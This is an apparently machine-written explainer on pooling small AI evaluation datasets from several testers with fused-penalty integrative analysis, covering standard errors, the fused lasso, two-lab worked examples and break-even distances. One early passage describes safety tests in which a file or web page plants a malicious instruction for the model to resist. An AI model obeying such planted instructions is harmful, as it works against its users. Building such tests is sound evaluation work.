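# Pooling AI evaluation data from different labs with a fused penalty

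## What would be pooled, and why is one lab's test set too small?

AI developers and outside testers measure a model by giving it tasks and counting how many it passes. The tests may measure capability, such as whether the model can break into a computer system, or safety, such as whether it refuses to help with fraud. Many tests contain only a few dozen tasks, so the scores are imprecise. Pooling, which means analysing the results of several testers together, could make them more precise. But testers rarely run their tests in the same way, and careless pooling mixes scores that measure different things.

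Statisticians have faced this problem before, mostly in biomedical research, and developed a family of methods for it called integrative analysis. An analyst takes the raw data from several studies and estimates a separate set of effects for each study, but does so jointly, so that data from one study can make the estimates for another more stable. One way to do this is with a fused penalty, which discourages any difference between two datasets' estimates.

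### A hacking test and a fraud test

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a joint exercise that included both kinds of test, run by government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. The capability half was agentic, meaning that the model had tools and could act over many steps. It used Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles. Each puzzle is an item, which is a single question, task or scenario with one scored outcome per attempt. The test set is the items that a tester runs. The tester may be the model's developer, another lab, a government institute or an independent group.

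The model works on a puzzle through a scaffold, a program that gives it tools (here a command line and the programming language Python) and lets it act in steps. A harness is the software that feeds items to the model and scores its answers. Both are part of the protocol, which is everything about how a test runs except the model and the items. In this exercise, the baseline protocol allowed ten attempts per item and 2.5 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. It also set the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, to 0.7. In other tests, the protocol includes whether the model's safeguards were on.

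The safety half had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the model passed only by refusing. In others, the user's request was harmless but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction. The model passed these if the malicious instruction was not carried out, but refusing the user's request counted as a failure. Human annotators decided each outcome, so their judgement was part of the protocol too.

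Most of the 156 tasks came from portions of seven public benchmarks, including 13 from one and 25 from another, often after some rewriting. A test set is therefore not the same as a benchmark, and two testers can name the same benchmark as their source without having any items in common. To check whether they do, an analyst needs item-level data, meaning the outcome of every item, and not only the summary score that testers usually publish.

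### How imprecise a small test set is

The number that an analyst wants to estimate is the target quantity. For the hacking test it might be one model's pass rate on puzzles of this kind under the baseline protocol. A different draw of 40 puzzles would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how large that luck of the draw typically is. If p is the pass rate and n the number of independent items, each outcome has variance p(1−p), the average of n outcomes has variance p(1−p)/n, and the standard error is the square root:

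standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

At a pass rate of 50%, this formula gives a standard error of 7.9 percentage points for 40 items, 3.5 for 200 and 2.2 for 500. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so a score of 50% on 40 items is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Halving the error takes four times as many items. *NetArena* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that manage computer networks, uses the same formula. Its intervals for competing agents overlapped with sets of 100 to 150 items.

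Frontier developers work with sets of this size and smaller. Of the five in the table, four come from OpenAI documents about GPT-6 Astra, one from *Path to Astra* (2026) and three from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The fifth comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to each score. The biology scores are shown before any correction for refusals.

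| Test set | Source | Items | Score | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting recent flaws in a browser engine | OpenAI | 20 | not stated as a pass rate | 11.2 at a score of 50% |
| Sandbox Bench: attacking software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI | 22 | 45.5% | 10.6 |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats | OpenAI | 60 | 63.3% | 6.2 |
| Refusing malicious computer-use tasks | Anthropic | 112 | 85.7% | 3.3 |
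| Virology troubleshooting | OpenAI | 322 | 55.8% | 2.8 |

The formula itself stops working for very small test sets. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, solved one of the 22 Sandbox Bench targets, and the usual interval around that 4.5% extends down to minus 4%, even though a pass rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this approximation for any test with fewer than a few hundred items. The Wilson interval, which works better with few items, gives roughly 1% to 22% for Sol and 27% to 65% for Astra. So 22 items were enough to show that Astra is better than Sol at this, but they are far too few to show whether a later model has moved from 45% to 55%.

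Running each item many times helps less than it seems to. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes variation in how likely the model is to pass different items from the randomness of each attempt at an item. Repeated attempts reduce only the error from that randomness. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office-work agents, attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.48, so ten attempts at each of 40 items would carry about as much information as 75 independent items. At a 50% pass rate, the standard error would be 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if all 400 outcomes were treated as independent. More attempts at the same 40 items could not bring it below 5.5. The correlation will differ from test to test, but it is unlikely to be zero.

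A test set can be as small as a single item. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack one simulated company network ten times each. One model succeeded six times and another three, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That 30-percentage-point difference has a standard error of about 21 points, so it is weak evidence even about this one network.

Items can also come in clusters. One of OpenAI's biology sets has 156 questions, three on each of 52 laboratory procedures, and a model that misreads a procedure may well miss all three. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that, on two popular tests, standard errors that allow for such clusters could be more than three times as large as those that ignore them.

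A lab could in principle write more items, but they can be expensive to run. An agentic item can involve a long run with tools, a simulated environment and a large bill for the model's output. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) sampled only part of each benchmark it drew on because running them whole was too expensive. Items also need to be secret and new so that models haven't already seen them. OpenAI built its 20-item set because Astra had scored 100% on an older public set of 41 flaws, ExploitBench, and may have seen some of those flaws in training. Flaws that are both severe and newer than a model's training data are scarce, which limits how many items a lab can add.

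Readers also don't always learn how imprecise a score is. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists several influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, that report scores without confidence intervals. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which gave any statistics.

### Between analysing alone and merging

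Suppose five testers have each run 40 different items on the same model. Separate estimation analyses each dataset alone and yields five scores, each with a standard error of about 7.9 points. Merging combines the datasets and estimates one common value from all 200 items, with a standard error of 3.5 points. This gain in precision is real if all five testers measured the same quantity. If one allowed a much larger token budget and another left the safeguards on, the merged score averages over an unplanned mix of protocols that no user will encounter.

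Integrative analysis with a fused penalty lies between these extremes. It pulls the five estimates toward each other and can make close ones exactly equal while leaving a distant one separate.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) uses another method between full pooling and separate estimates. Its hierarchical model treats a model's pass rates on different tasks as draws from a common distribution, which stabilizes the estimates for tasks with few items. In the paper's simulated example, model B is 2.5 points better than model A on one task with 200 questions and equal to it on two much larger tasks. The hierarchical model detected the difference, while resampling the questions did not. But the model's prior, or starting assumption, already put B 2.5 points ahead and had the weight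 of 4,000 imaginary questions per task, so much of the extra precision came from that assumption. Any method between full pooling and separate estimates borrows information in some similar way, and its estimates are only as reliable as the justification for doing so.

### Which numbers are supposed to be alike?

That reason depends on what the labs have measured, and people who propose pooling AI test results can have three different situations in mind.

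Several organizations may test the same model. Besides OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, the nonprofit SecureBio tested its knowledge of biology, and the security company Irregular ran its own hacking suites. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of the 22 challenges in one suite at least once. Because one model has one set of abilities, the estimates should agree when the items and protocols match, but often they don't match. For its upper estimates in biology, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, while SecureBio left refused questions out. SecureBio also tested a pre-release version, so whether the testers used the same model needs checking too.

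The situation is different when each developer tests its own model. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on the 41 flaws of ExploitBench, and OpenAI tested Astra on the same flaws. They also scored the runs differently. OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ended in full control of the program, whereas the nearest figure from Anthropic counts the partial steps achieved in three attempts picked at random. Because both the model and the tester differ, a gap between the two scores could come from either. There is also no common pass rate to estimate, since there is no particular reason to expect two different models to be equally good. A penalty that pulled their scores together would shrink the difference that most readers want to know.

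Finally, each lab may measure how the same factor affects its own model, such as how much a larger token budget raises the pass rate or how much an added safeguard reduces harmful answers. Results on ExploitGym, a set of 869 software flaws for a model to exploit, are close to an example. Anthropic reports successes within two hours and within six, and OpenAI reports the success rate as the number of output tokens grows. A larger budget could help both models by a similar amount even if their pass rates differ, but hours would first have to be converted into tokens. The joint exercise by the government institutes is a closer example. Its testers started from a shared baseline and changed one setting at a time, including the temperature, the token limit and the tools. Seah and colleagues then estimated the effects together in a hierarchical model. Labs that work independently don't usually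 share a baseline.

Percentage points are a poor scale for comparing effects across labs, because a model that already passes 90% of items has little room to gain. Statistical models of pass/fail outcomes usually work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the pass rate divided by the fail rate. For example, a pass rate of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and the logarithm of 3 is 1.10. An increase of 1 in log-odds takes one model from 50% to 73% and another from 90% to 96%. These gains of 23 and 6 percentage points are the same size in log-odds, so a fused penalty on that scale could set them equal.

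Comparing one factor's effect across labs is closest to the problem integrative analysis was built for. In a typical biomedical use, several studies each relate the activity of many genes to a disease. The studies differ in their patients and equipment, and researchers do not expect the disease to be equally common in all of them, but they ask whether a given gene has the same effect in each. A gene's activity is a covariate, a recorded property that may help explain the outcome. In an AI test, the covariate can be a token budget or a safeguard. A lab that scores leniently will have higher pass rates throughout, but if it is equally lenient with small and large budgets, the leniency largely cancels when the analyst compares the two.

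An effect is less precise than a single pass rate because it is the difference between two pass rates and carries the error of both. With 40 separate items under each setting and pass rates near 50%, its standard error is 11.2 points. Running the same items under both settings reduces this error, since a hard item is hard under either. According to a formula that Longjohn and colleagues give, a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores cuts the standard error by about 30%, to 7.9 points. Even then, a lab with 40 items would usually miss a budget effect of ten points.

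## How does integrative analysis with a fused penalty work?

Integrative analysis grew out of genomics, where a laboratory can measure thousands of genes in each patient but can rarely recruit many patients. In *Horizontal and vertical integrative analysis methods for mental disorders omics data*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) had 20,515 measurements of gene activity for each of only 86 people. After they matched these to a second kind of genetic data, 71 people remained: 23 with bipolar disorder, 24 with schizophrenia and 24 with neither. When there are far more variables than people, very different sets of genes can fit the data equally well, and an analysis will select some genes by coincidence. Statisticians call this the "large p, small n" problem, where p is the number of variables and n the number of people.

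Several groups often study the same disease, so it makes sense to use all their data. Meta-analysis, the older method, analyses each study alone and then combines summary statistics such as average effects. Integrative analysis starts from the raw data of all the studies. *Penalized integrative analysis under the accelerated failure time model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that integrative analysis performs better than meta-analysis. This may be because it can detect weaker effects. If a gene falls just short of the threshold in each of four studies, comparing the four resulting lists of genes will miss it, but a joint analysis may find it.

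The pooled studies must be comparable, however. Zhang and colleagues pool independent studies "with comparable designs", and *Promoting Similarity of Sparsity Structures in Integrative Analysis with Penalization* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) sets the same condition. According to *Microarray Meta-Analysis and Cross-Platform Normalization*, a review of ways to combine gene-activity studies, the studies must test the same hypothesis or run under comparable conditions, but nobody has yet determined how similar they must be.

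The calculation doesn't check this condition. It returns coefficients for any set of numbers, so someone has to compare the designs beforehand, which for AI evaluations means reading the protocols. The joint exercise by government institutes would probably qualify, since its testers started from a shared baseline. OpenAI's and Anthropic's runs on ExploitBench would not qualify, at least until someone rescored them under one rule.

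### Choosing the same variables or the same values

The early methods were for finding out which genes matter. As Chang, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Integrative Learning of Structured High-Dimensional Data from Multiple Datasets*, tell the history, a 2011 method by Ma and colleagues assumed that the same genes matter in every dataset but let the size of each gene's effect differ. It did this with a group penalty. If a gene has coefficients β₁, β₂ and so on in the different datasets, the penalty is

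λ × √(β₁² + β₂² + …)

The penalty puts a gene's coefficients from all the datasets under one square root, so the fit sets them to zero in every dataset or in none. It doesn't push them toward similar sizes, so a selected gene could have an effect of 0.2 in one study and 2.0 in another. Later methods, from 2014 on, also allowed a gene to have an effect in some datasets and not in others.

Other penalties act on the sizes of the coefficients. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Integrative Analysis of High-throughput Cancer Studies With Contrasted Penalization*, smoothed each gene's coefficients across several cancer datasets, which brings them closer together. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of cancer omics commonality and difference via community fusion*, object that such smoothing yields estimates that are similar but never identical, so it can't show which effects two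 datasets have in common. A fused penalty can make them identical. One of the penalties that Wang, Shi and colleagues tried encourages a much weaker kind of agreement, because it compares only the signs of a gene's two coefficients. This penalty is largest when the gene raises the risk of one disease and lowers the risk of the other, and smaller when the gene has an effect in only one of them.

The variable-selection half of this tradition is of little use for AI evaluations. An analyst of test results might have only a handful of covariates, such as the token budget and whether safeguards were on, and chose them for a reason. Each lab lacks precision, so the relevant penalties are the ones on size.

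Huang and colleagues also warn that smoothing the sizes of coefficients makes sense only if the covariates have highly consistent scales in all datasets. Anthropic's and OpenAI's results on ExploitGym, one set in hours and the other in tokens, would not meet this requirement as they stand. Huang and colleagues add that even on a common scale the effects may have no reason to be similar, for example when the datasets concern different diseases.

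The fused penalty came from the analysis of single datasets. *Dimension Reduction via Supervised Clustering of Regression Coefficients* (2022) traces it to the fused lasso, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2005. Their penalty compared the coefficients of neighbouring covariates within one model, whereas integrative analysis compares the same covariate's coefficients across datasets.

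### The objective function

Suppose there are K datasets, each with its own statistical model. The model for dataset k has a set of coefficients βₖ, made up of an intercept, which sets the general level of the outcome, and one coefficient for each covariate. The analyst looks for the coefficients that make this total as small as possible:

L₁(β₁) + L₂(β₂) + … + L_K(β_K) + λ × (the sum of |βₖⱼ − βₘⱼ| over every covariate j and every pair of datasets k and m)

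Each L is the loss for one dataset, a number that grows as the model fits that dataset worse. For a continuous outcome it is usually a sum of squared errors. For pass/fail outcomes it is the negative log-likelihood. An item adds −log(p) to the loss if the AI passed it and −log(1 − p) if the AI failed, where p is the fitted probability of a pass. An item with a fitted probability of 90% adds 0.11 if the AI passes and 2.30 if it fails, so confident mistakes increase the loss heavily.

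Each loss depends only on the coefficients of its own dataset, so only the penalty connects the datasets. If λ is zero, minimizing the total is the same as separate estimation. Otherwise, the penalty adds λ to the total for every unit of difference between two coefficients, so a difference remains only if closing it would increase the losses by more than it would reduce the penalty. As the analyst raises λ, coefficients become equal one after another until each covariate has a single value for all datasets, which is equivalent to merging them.

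Penalizing the absolute difference between estimates allows them to be exactly equal. A squared penalty barely falls as a small gap shrinks to zero, so the fit typically leaves some gap. The absolute penalty keeps falling at the same rate all the way to zero. *The joint lasso*, which compares the two versions, attributes the exact equality to the absolute penalty's sharp corner at zero.

Analysts also have to decide how much each dataset should count. Chang and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, divide each dataset's loss by its number of observations so that a large dataset can't dominate. This weighting changes the merged estimate. Suppose one lab recorded 24 passes on 40 items and another recorded 45 on 100. Counting every item equally gives a merged pass rate of 69 out of 140, or 49.3%, whereas counting every lab equally gives the midpoint of 60% and 45%, or 52.5%. Counting items equally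 gives the more precise estimate if both labs measured the same thing, and the two-lab example below counts them that way.

### Tang and Song's procedure

*Fused Lasso Approach in Regression Coefficients Clustering* (Tang and Song, 2016) presents a method designed for combining many small datasets. The method aims to identify which datasets share a coefficient without running a hypothesis test for each pair, because the number of tests grows quickly. Ten datasets form 45 pairs, so three covariates would require 135 tests.

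Song also worked on the method's direct forerunner, which follows much the same steps. In *Fused Lasso with the Adaptation of Parameter Ordering in Combining Multiple Studies*, Wang, Wang and Song analysed surveys of people who inject drugs in five regions of a Chinese province. They examined whether needle sharing had the same association with HIV infection in every region. The outcome was HIV status, a yes/no result like a pass or a fail.

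Both methods begin by estimating effects separately for each dataset. In the HIV data, the estimated effect of needle sharing, in log-odds per standard deviation, was 0.02 in region D, 0.31 in E, 0.63 in C, 0.79 in A and 0.93 in B.

The analyst then ranks the estimates, as in the list just given, and penalises only the differences between neighbours in the ranking: D and E, E and C, C and A, A and B. This takes four penalties instead of the ten needed for all pairs, or nine instead of 45 with ten datasets. The other pairs don't need their own penalties. For example, the distance from D to C is the distance from D to E plus the distance from E to C, so the penalties on those two differences already penalise it. The analyst repeats the ranking for each covariate, because the region where needle sharing has the strongest effect may not be the region where syphilis does.

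Each neighbouring pair has an adaptive weight that multiplies λ, usually one divided by the gap between the separate estimates. Regions A and B are 0.14 apart, so their weight is about 7, while C and E are 0.32 apart, so theirs is about 3. As λ increases, small gaps therefore close sooner than large ones. But the weight depends only on the gap, not on how precise the estimates are, so two tiny datasets whose estimates are far apart by chance get the same light penalty as two large datasets that really differ.

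Finally, the analyst repeats the fit for many values of λ and chooses one. Wang, Wang and Song use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds log(n) to the misfit for every distinct coefficient value, where n is the sample size. A fit with fewer distinct values therefore has a better BIC if it describes the data almost as well. Tang and Song use an extended BIC, which adds another term that depends on how many models of the same size the analyst could have chosen from.

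In the HIV data, BIC was lowest at a λ of about 1. The table shows the effects of needle sharing before and after fusion. The last column gives each region's intercept as the infection rate for a person with average covariate values.

| Region | Effect, separate | Effect, fused | Infection rate at average covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.02 | −0.05 | 12% |
| E | 0.31 | 0.32 | 32% |
| C | 0.63 | 0.62 | 5% |
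| A | 0.79 | 0.78 | 4% |
| B | 0.93 | 0.78 | 2% |

Regions A and B now share one value, and the others remain separate. Wang, Wang and Song left the intercepts out of the fusion, so each region has its own intercept. One region can therefore have 15 times the infection rate of another, and the analysis can still compare how needle sharing relates to infection in each.

An estimated difference of exactly zero doesn't show that there is no difference. The fused difference between A and B is zero, but its 95% confidence interval, corrected for the bias that the penalty causes, runs from −0.27 to 0.27, so the data are compatible with a sizeable difference in either direction. Further tests can also change the grouping. The penalty had kept C separate from A and B, but when Wang, Wang and Song tested the remaining gaps, they couldn't distinguish C from A (p = 0.105), so they concluded that all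 three form one group.

Tang and Song's software handles coefficients outside the fusion differently. In R Documentation's *metafuse*, the manual for their package, each covariate has a flag that is 1 if its coefficient may differ between datasets and 0 if the analyst assumes it is the same in all of them. Setting the flag to 0 leaves the covariate out of the search for groups and gives it one coefficient across all datasets from the start. An analyst who set the intercept's flag to 0 to get the equivalent of the separate regional intercepts would instead get one intercept for all datasets. The manual also describes a setting that adds a second penalty, which pulls coefficients toward zero.

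Hector (2022), in *Fused mean structure learning in data integration with dependence*, objects that fusing one coefficient at a time can leave different parts of a single model resting on different data. In AI terms, lab A's budget effect might come from A, B and C together, and its safeguard effect from A and D. The analyst would learn something about each effect, but not clearly whether to pool A's data with another lab's. Hector's penalty adds up the differences over all coefficients before penalizing them, so two data sources end up with either the same model or different ones. The penalty also stops growing once two sources are far enough apart, so it doesn't pull clearly different sources together. Hector applies the method to 15 brain regions in two populations, American and European, treating them as 30 sources to find which can be combined.

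Hector's version is for deciding whether two datasets are interchangeable. That is a stricter standard than in the HIV example, where the regions had very different infection rates but two of them still shared an effect. With whole-model fusion, a lab that scores more leniently than the others would have to be kept separate, even if a larger budget helped its model exactly as much as theirs.

### Two labs and one pass rate

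As a simple example, suppose two labs test the same model and there are no covariates. The model passes 24 of Lab A's 40 items (60%) and 45 of Lab B's 100 items (45%).

In log-odds, lab A's score is log(24/16) = 0.405 and lab B's is log(45/55) = −0.201. The variance of an estimated log-odds is approximately 1/passes + 1/failures. This gives 1/24 + 1/16 = 0.104 for lab A and 1/45 + 1/55 = 0.040 for lab B. The gap between the labs is 0.606, and its standard error is the square root of the summed variances, or 0.38. So the labs are 1.6 standard errors apart, which could easily be due to chance.

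Let a and b be the fused estimates. With a squared-error loss for each lab, weighted by the inverse of its variance, the total to minimize is

(a − 0.405)² / (2 × 0.104) + (b + 0.201)² / (2 × 0.040) + λ|a − b|

The algorithm of Wang, Wang and Song uses a squared approximation of this sort too, and updates it at each round. As long as a is above b, lowering a by a small amount saves λ per unit on the penalty. It costs (0.405 − a)/0.104 per unit on lab A's loss, and this cost rises as a moves away from 0.405. The best a is where the cost equals the saving, and the same reasoning applies to b from below:

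a = 0.405 − 0.104λ

b = −0.201 + 0.040λ

The penalty moves each estimate by λ times that estimate's variance. Lab A has the smaller test set, which provides weaker evidence for its estimate. Its variance is about 2.6 times lab B's, so its estimate moves about 2.6 times as far.

As λ increases, the gap between the two estimates shrinks by 0.104 + 0.040 per unit. The estimates meet when λ equals the initial gap divided by the summed variances, 0.606/0.145, which is about 4.2. At larger values of λ they stay equal, because separating them would increase the penalty more than it would improve the fit.

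| λ | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 46.0% |
| 2 | 54.9% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 52.3% | 48.0% |
| 4 | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| 4.2 or more | 49.2% | 49.2% |

The exact loss for pass/fail data gives nearly the same numbers and a simpler way to think about λ. Setting the slope of the total to zero gives estimates of (24 − λ)/40 for lab A and (45 + λ)/100 for lab B. The penalty in effect moves λ passes from the lab with the higher score to the other. At λ = 2, lab A's 24 passes become 22, or 55%, and lab B's 45 become 47, or 47%. Lab A's estimate moves more because two passes are five percentage points on a 40-item test and two points on a 100-item test. The estimates meet when λ is about 4.3, where both equal the merged rate of 69 out of 140.

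The exact version also works with perfect scores. A model that passes all of 41 items, as GPT-6 Astra did on ExploitBench, has infinite log-odds, so the squared-error version doesn't work. With the exact loss and a λ of 1, a pull toward a lower-scoring lab lowers the fitted score from 41 out of 41 to 40 out of 41. But the adaptive weights still require a finite separate estimate for each lab, so an analyst would first have to adjust the perfect score, for instance by adding half a pass and half a failure.

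Adaptive weights change the λ at which the labs' estimates fuse. If the penalty weight is λ divided by the gap between the estimates, they fuse once λ reaches the gap squared divided by the sum of their variances. This threshold is the square of the number of standard errors between them, here 1.6 squared, or about 2.5. Doubling the gap therefore quadruples the λ needed to fuse the estimates, rather than doubling it as it does without adaptive weights.

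BIC adds log(140) = 4.9 to the misfit for each distinct value in the model. Estimating the labs separately gives the best fit but takes two values. Merging them removes one value and increases the misfit by about 2.5, less than the 4.9 saved, so BIC selects the merged model. It would never select an intermediate λ such as 2, because the model would fit worse than separate estimation and still have two values. With two labs and no covariates, the method therefore reduces to a test of whether to merge, and the test favors merging. Lab A's model would have to pass at least 27 of its 40 items for BIC to keep the labs apart. With 26 passes, the scores would be 65% and 45%, and BIC would still select a single pass rate for both labs.

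This small example doesn't need item-level data because the fit uses only the four counts of passes and failures. A model with covariates that vary between items or attempts would need the raw outcomes.

### Results on simulated and real data

Simulations can show whether the method recovers the right coefficients, because whoever writes the simulation knows them. Tang and Song repeated their first simulation 1,000 times, each with 10 studies of 100 observations. The table gives the mean squared error for the coefficient whose true value varied most between studies, for a continuous outcome (linear regression) and a yes/no outcome (logistic regression).

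| Method | Continuous outcome | Yes/no outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fused | 0.004 | 0.069 |
| Separate | 0.012 | 0.091 |
| Merged | 0.603 | 0.607 |

Merging does very badly here, almost equally so for both kinds of outcome. The error comes from giving one value to ten studies whose true values differ, so collecting more data in each study would not reduce it. But this coefficient is the least favourable one for merging. Merging would be hard to beat for a coefficient that is the same in all ten studies.

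The comparison with separate estimation matters more for AI evaluations. In that comparison, fusion cut the error by two thirds for the continuous outcome but by only a quarter for the yes/no outcome.

The reason is that a pass or a fail carries little information. For a covariate with a variance of one, the estimated effect from 100 yes/no outcomes has a variance of at least 4/100, or 0.04, and more when the pass rate is far from 50%. With 100 continuous outcomes whose noise has a variance of one, it is about 0.01. Noisier separate estimates can leave more room for fusion to help, but they also make the grouping less reliable, because studies are grouped using those same estimates. In the logistic simulation, the estimates for two studies with identical true coefficients would typically differ by about 0.43 by chance, compared with 0.15 in the linear one. The ranking then often puts studies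 in the wrong order, and real gaps are hard to distinguish from chance differences. If the grouping had worked as well as it did for the continuous outcome, the error would have fallen to about 0.03 instead of 0.069.

Wang, Wang and Song directly measured how accurately their method groups coefficients, using a simulation of eight studies with a continuous outcome. Some of the true coefficients were equal and others differed by as little as 0.3. With 100 subjects per study, each measured four times, the method kept every pair of different coefficients separate in only 26% of runs. With 400 subjects per study, it did so in 84% of runs.

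The same simulation compared penalizing only neighbours with penalizing all pairs. With 100 subjects per study, the neighbours-only penalty found every truly equal pair in 42% of runs, and the all-pairs penalty did so in 22%. When finding 90% of the equal pairs was enough, the advantage disappeared, with rates of 54% and 57%. When the neighbours-only method was given the true order of the coefficients instead of an estimate, it found every equal pair in 57% of runs, so errors in the estimated order lower the success rate somewhat.

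All of these studies had at least 100 observations, and many AI test sets have fewer. If a lab had 40 items, estimates from its data alone would have about two and a half times the variance of the separate estimates in Tang and Song's logistic simulation, other things being equal. They would also be an even poorer basis for deciding which labs to group.

For real data, Tang and Song used a household survey. The true coefficients are unknown, so they compared predictions. They left out one observation, fitted the model to the rest, predicted the missing outcome, and repeated this for each observation. The error was 0.950 for the fused fit, 0.945 for separate estimation and 0.953 for merging. Separate estimation had the lowest error, but the highest was less than 1% above it. The fused fit had the advantage of using fewer distinct coefficients than separate estimation.

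However, prediction error on single outcomes is not very sensitive to mistakes in the estimates. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 50%. Predicting 50% for every item gives a mean squared error of 0.25, and predicting 55% gives 0.2525. A five-point mistake would matter a great deal when comparing two models, but it raises the prediction error by only 1%. So the near tie in the household survey doesn't show whether fusion made the coefficients better or worse.

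## When does pooling reduce error, and when does it add error?

Borrowing other labs' results reduces the variance of a lab's estimate, which is the random part of its error. If the other labs' true pass rates differ from its own, borrowing also adds bias, the systematic part. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so we can calculate how far the labs' true pass rates can differ before merging their results increases the error.

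### The break-even distance

Suppose three labs each run n items on the same model, with pass rates near 50%, and each lab wants the pass rate under its own protocol. A lab's own score has no bias and a variance of 0.25/n. The merged score rests on three times as many items, so its variance is 0.25/(3n). However, it estimates the average of the three labs' true rates. If one lab's true rate is a distance d from that average, merging adds d² to that lab's squared error. Merging is better for that lab if

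0.25/(3n) + d² < 0.25/n

Rearranging gives d < √(1/(6n)). With 40 items per lab, the limit on d is √(1/240), or 6.5 percentage points. With 500 items, it is √(1/3000), or 1.8 points.

| Items per lab | Standard error, separate | Standard error, merged | Break-even distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.9 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

With three labs, the break-even distance is always 0.82 times the standard error of a single lab's score. Scores from small test sets have more random error for pooling to remove, so pooling can reduce their total error even when protocols differ more.

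For example, suppose two labs have a true rate of 50% and a third, which scores more leniently, has 60%. The average is 53.3%. With 40 items each, merging their data cuts the typical error of the two stricter labs from 7.9 percentage points to 5.7 and raises the lenient lab's slightly, to 8.1. With 500 items each, merging raises the stricter labs' error from 2.2 points to 3.6 and the lenient lab's to 6.8.

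The rule also applies to effects, such as the gain from a larger token budget. An effect estimated from 40 separate items under each setting has a standard error of 11.2 points. Merging three labs' estimates would therefore reduce error as long as each lab's true effect was within 9.1 points of the average of the three.

The risk of pooling depends on a lab's size. If a lab with 40 items pools its data with two labs that have 500 each and agree with each other, pooling reduces the small lab's error as long as its true rate is within 8.1 points of theirs. Even with an 8.1-point gap, the small lab's data would shift the larger labs' estimates by only 0.3 points.

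A simulation shows the same pattern in a more complicated model. In *Simultaneous Estimation and Dataset Selection for Transfer Learning in High Dimensions*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) study how to improve estimates for one target dataset using data from others, some of which may be misleading. In the supplement, they simulated a target dataset, two similar datasets and two dissimilar ones, with 400 observations in each. Merging all five raised the target's error from 0.91 to 1.28 when the outcome was continuous, but lowered it slightly, from 1.47 to 1.43, when the outcome was yes/no. Yes/no outcomes carry less information, so the target's own estimate was poor enough that even partly misleading data helped.

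At the break-even distance, a merged score has the same typical error as a separate score, but its 95% interval is much narrower. With 40 items, the interval extends 8.9 points each way instead of 15.5, and it would contain the lab's true rate only 71% of the time.

### Pulling estimates toward a shared centre

Analysts can't simply look up whether merging will help, because they don't know the true distances. Duan and Wang (2023), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, propose an estimator that doesn't need them. For m labs with observed scores x₁ to xₘ, it chooses the estimates θ₁ to θₘ and a centre c that minimize

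½(θ₁ − x₁)² + … + ½(θₘ − xₘ)² + λ(|θ₁ − c| + … + |θₘ − c|)

This is related to the fused penalty, but it compares each estimate with a shared centre instead of with the other estimates. It can also make estimates exactly equal, because any number of them can equal the centre.

The centre is a Huber estimate, a mean that limits the influence of distant scores by treating any score more than λ away as if it were only λ away. Each lab's estimate is its own score moved λ toward the centre, or the centre itself if the score is within λ of it.

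Suppose three labs score 45%, 50% and 80%, and λ is 10 points. The centre is 52.5%. The two lower scores are 7.5 and 2.5 points below it, which balances the third score because its distance above the centre is capped at 10 points. Both lower estimates become 52.5%, and the third falls from 80% to 70%. If the third lab had scored 95%, the centre would still be 52.5%, but the ordinary mean would rise from 58.3% to 63.3%.

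An outlying lab therefore does limited harm to the other labs' estimates, but the harm isn't negligible with so few labs. Without the third lab, the other two estimates would have merged at 47.5%, so the third lab shifts them by five points. One outlier among ten labs would shift the other nine estimates by at most 1.1 points, if those nine were close together.

The method also limits the harm to each lab, because no estimate can end up more than λ from its own dataset's mean. The penalty's slope is never steeper than λ, so moving an estimate any further would worsen its fit to the lab's own data by more than it reduced the penalty. When labs differ in size, Duan and Wang set each lab's λ in proportion to 1/√n, so the estimate for a lab with 40 items could move about 3.5 times as far as the estimate for a lab with 500.

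Li and colleagues go further and remove the influence of distant datasets on the target's estimate altogether. Their penalty, like Hector's, stops growing once a dataset's coefficients are more than a distance τ from the target's. In the five-dataset simulation, this method found both useful datasets in every run and lowered the error to 0.58 for the continuous outcome and 1.33 for the yes/no outcome. However, the analyst has to choose τ as well as λ.

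### What the error bound guarantees

Duan and Wang prove an upper bound on the average squared error of their estimator. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

1/(mn) + min(δ², 1/n) + ε/n

Here m is the number of labs and n is the number of items each lab ran. A share ε of the labs may be outliers, whose true rates can be anything, and the true rates of the other labs lie within δ of some common value. Errors and distances are in standard deviations of a single outcome. At a pass rate near 50%, one standard deviation is about 50 percentage points.

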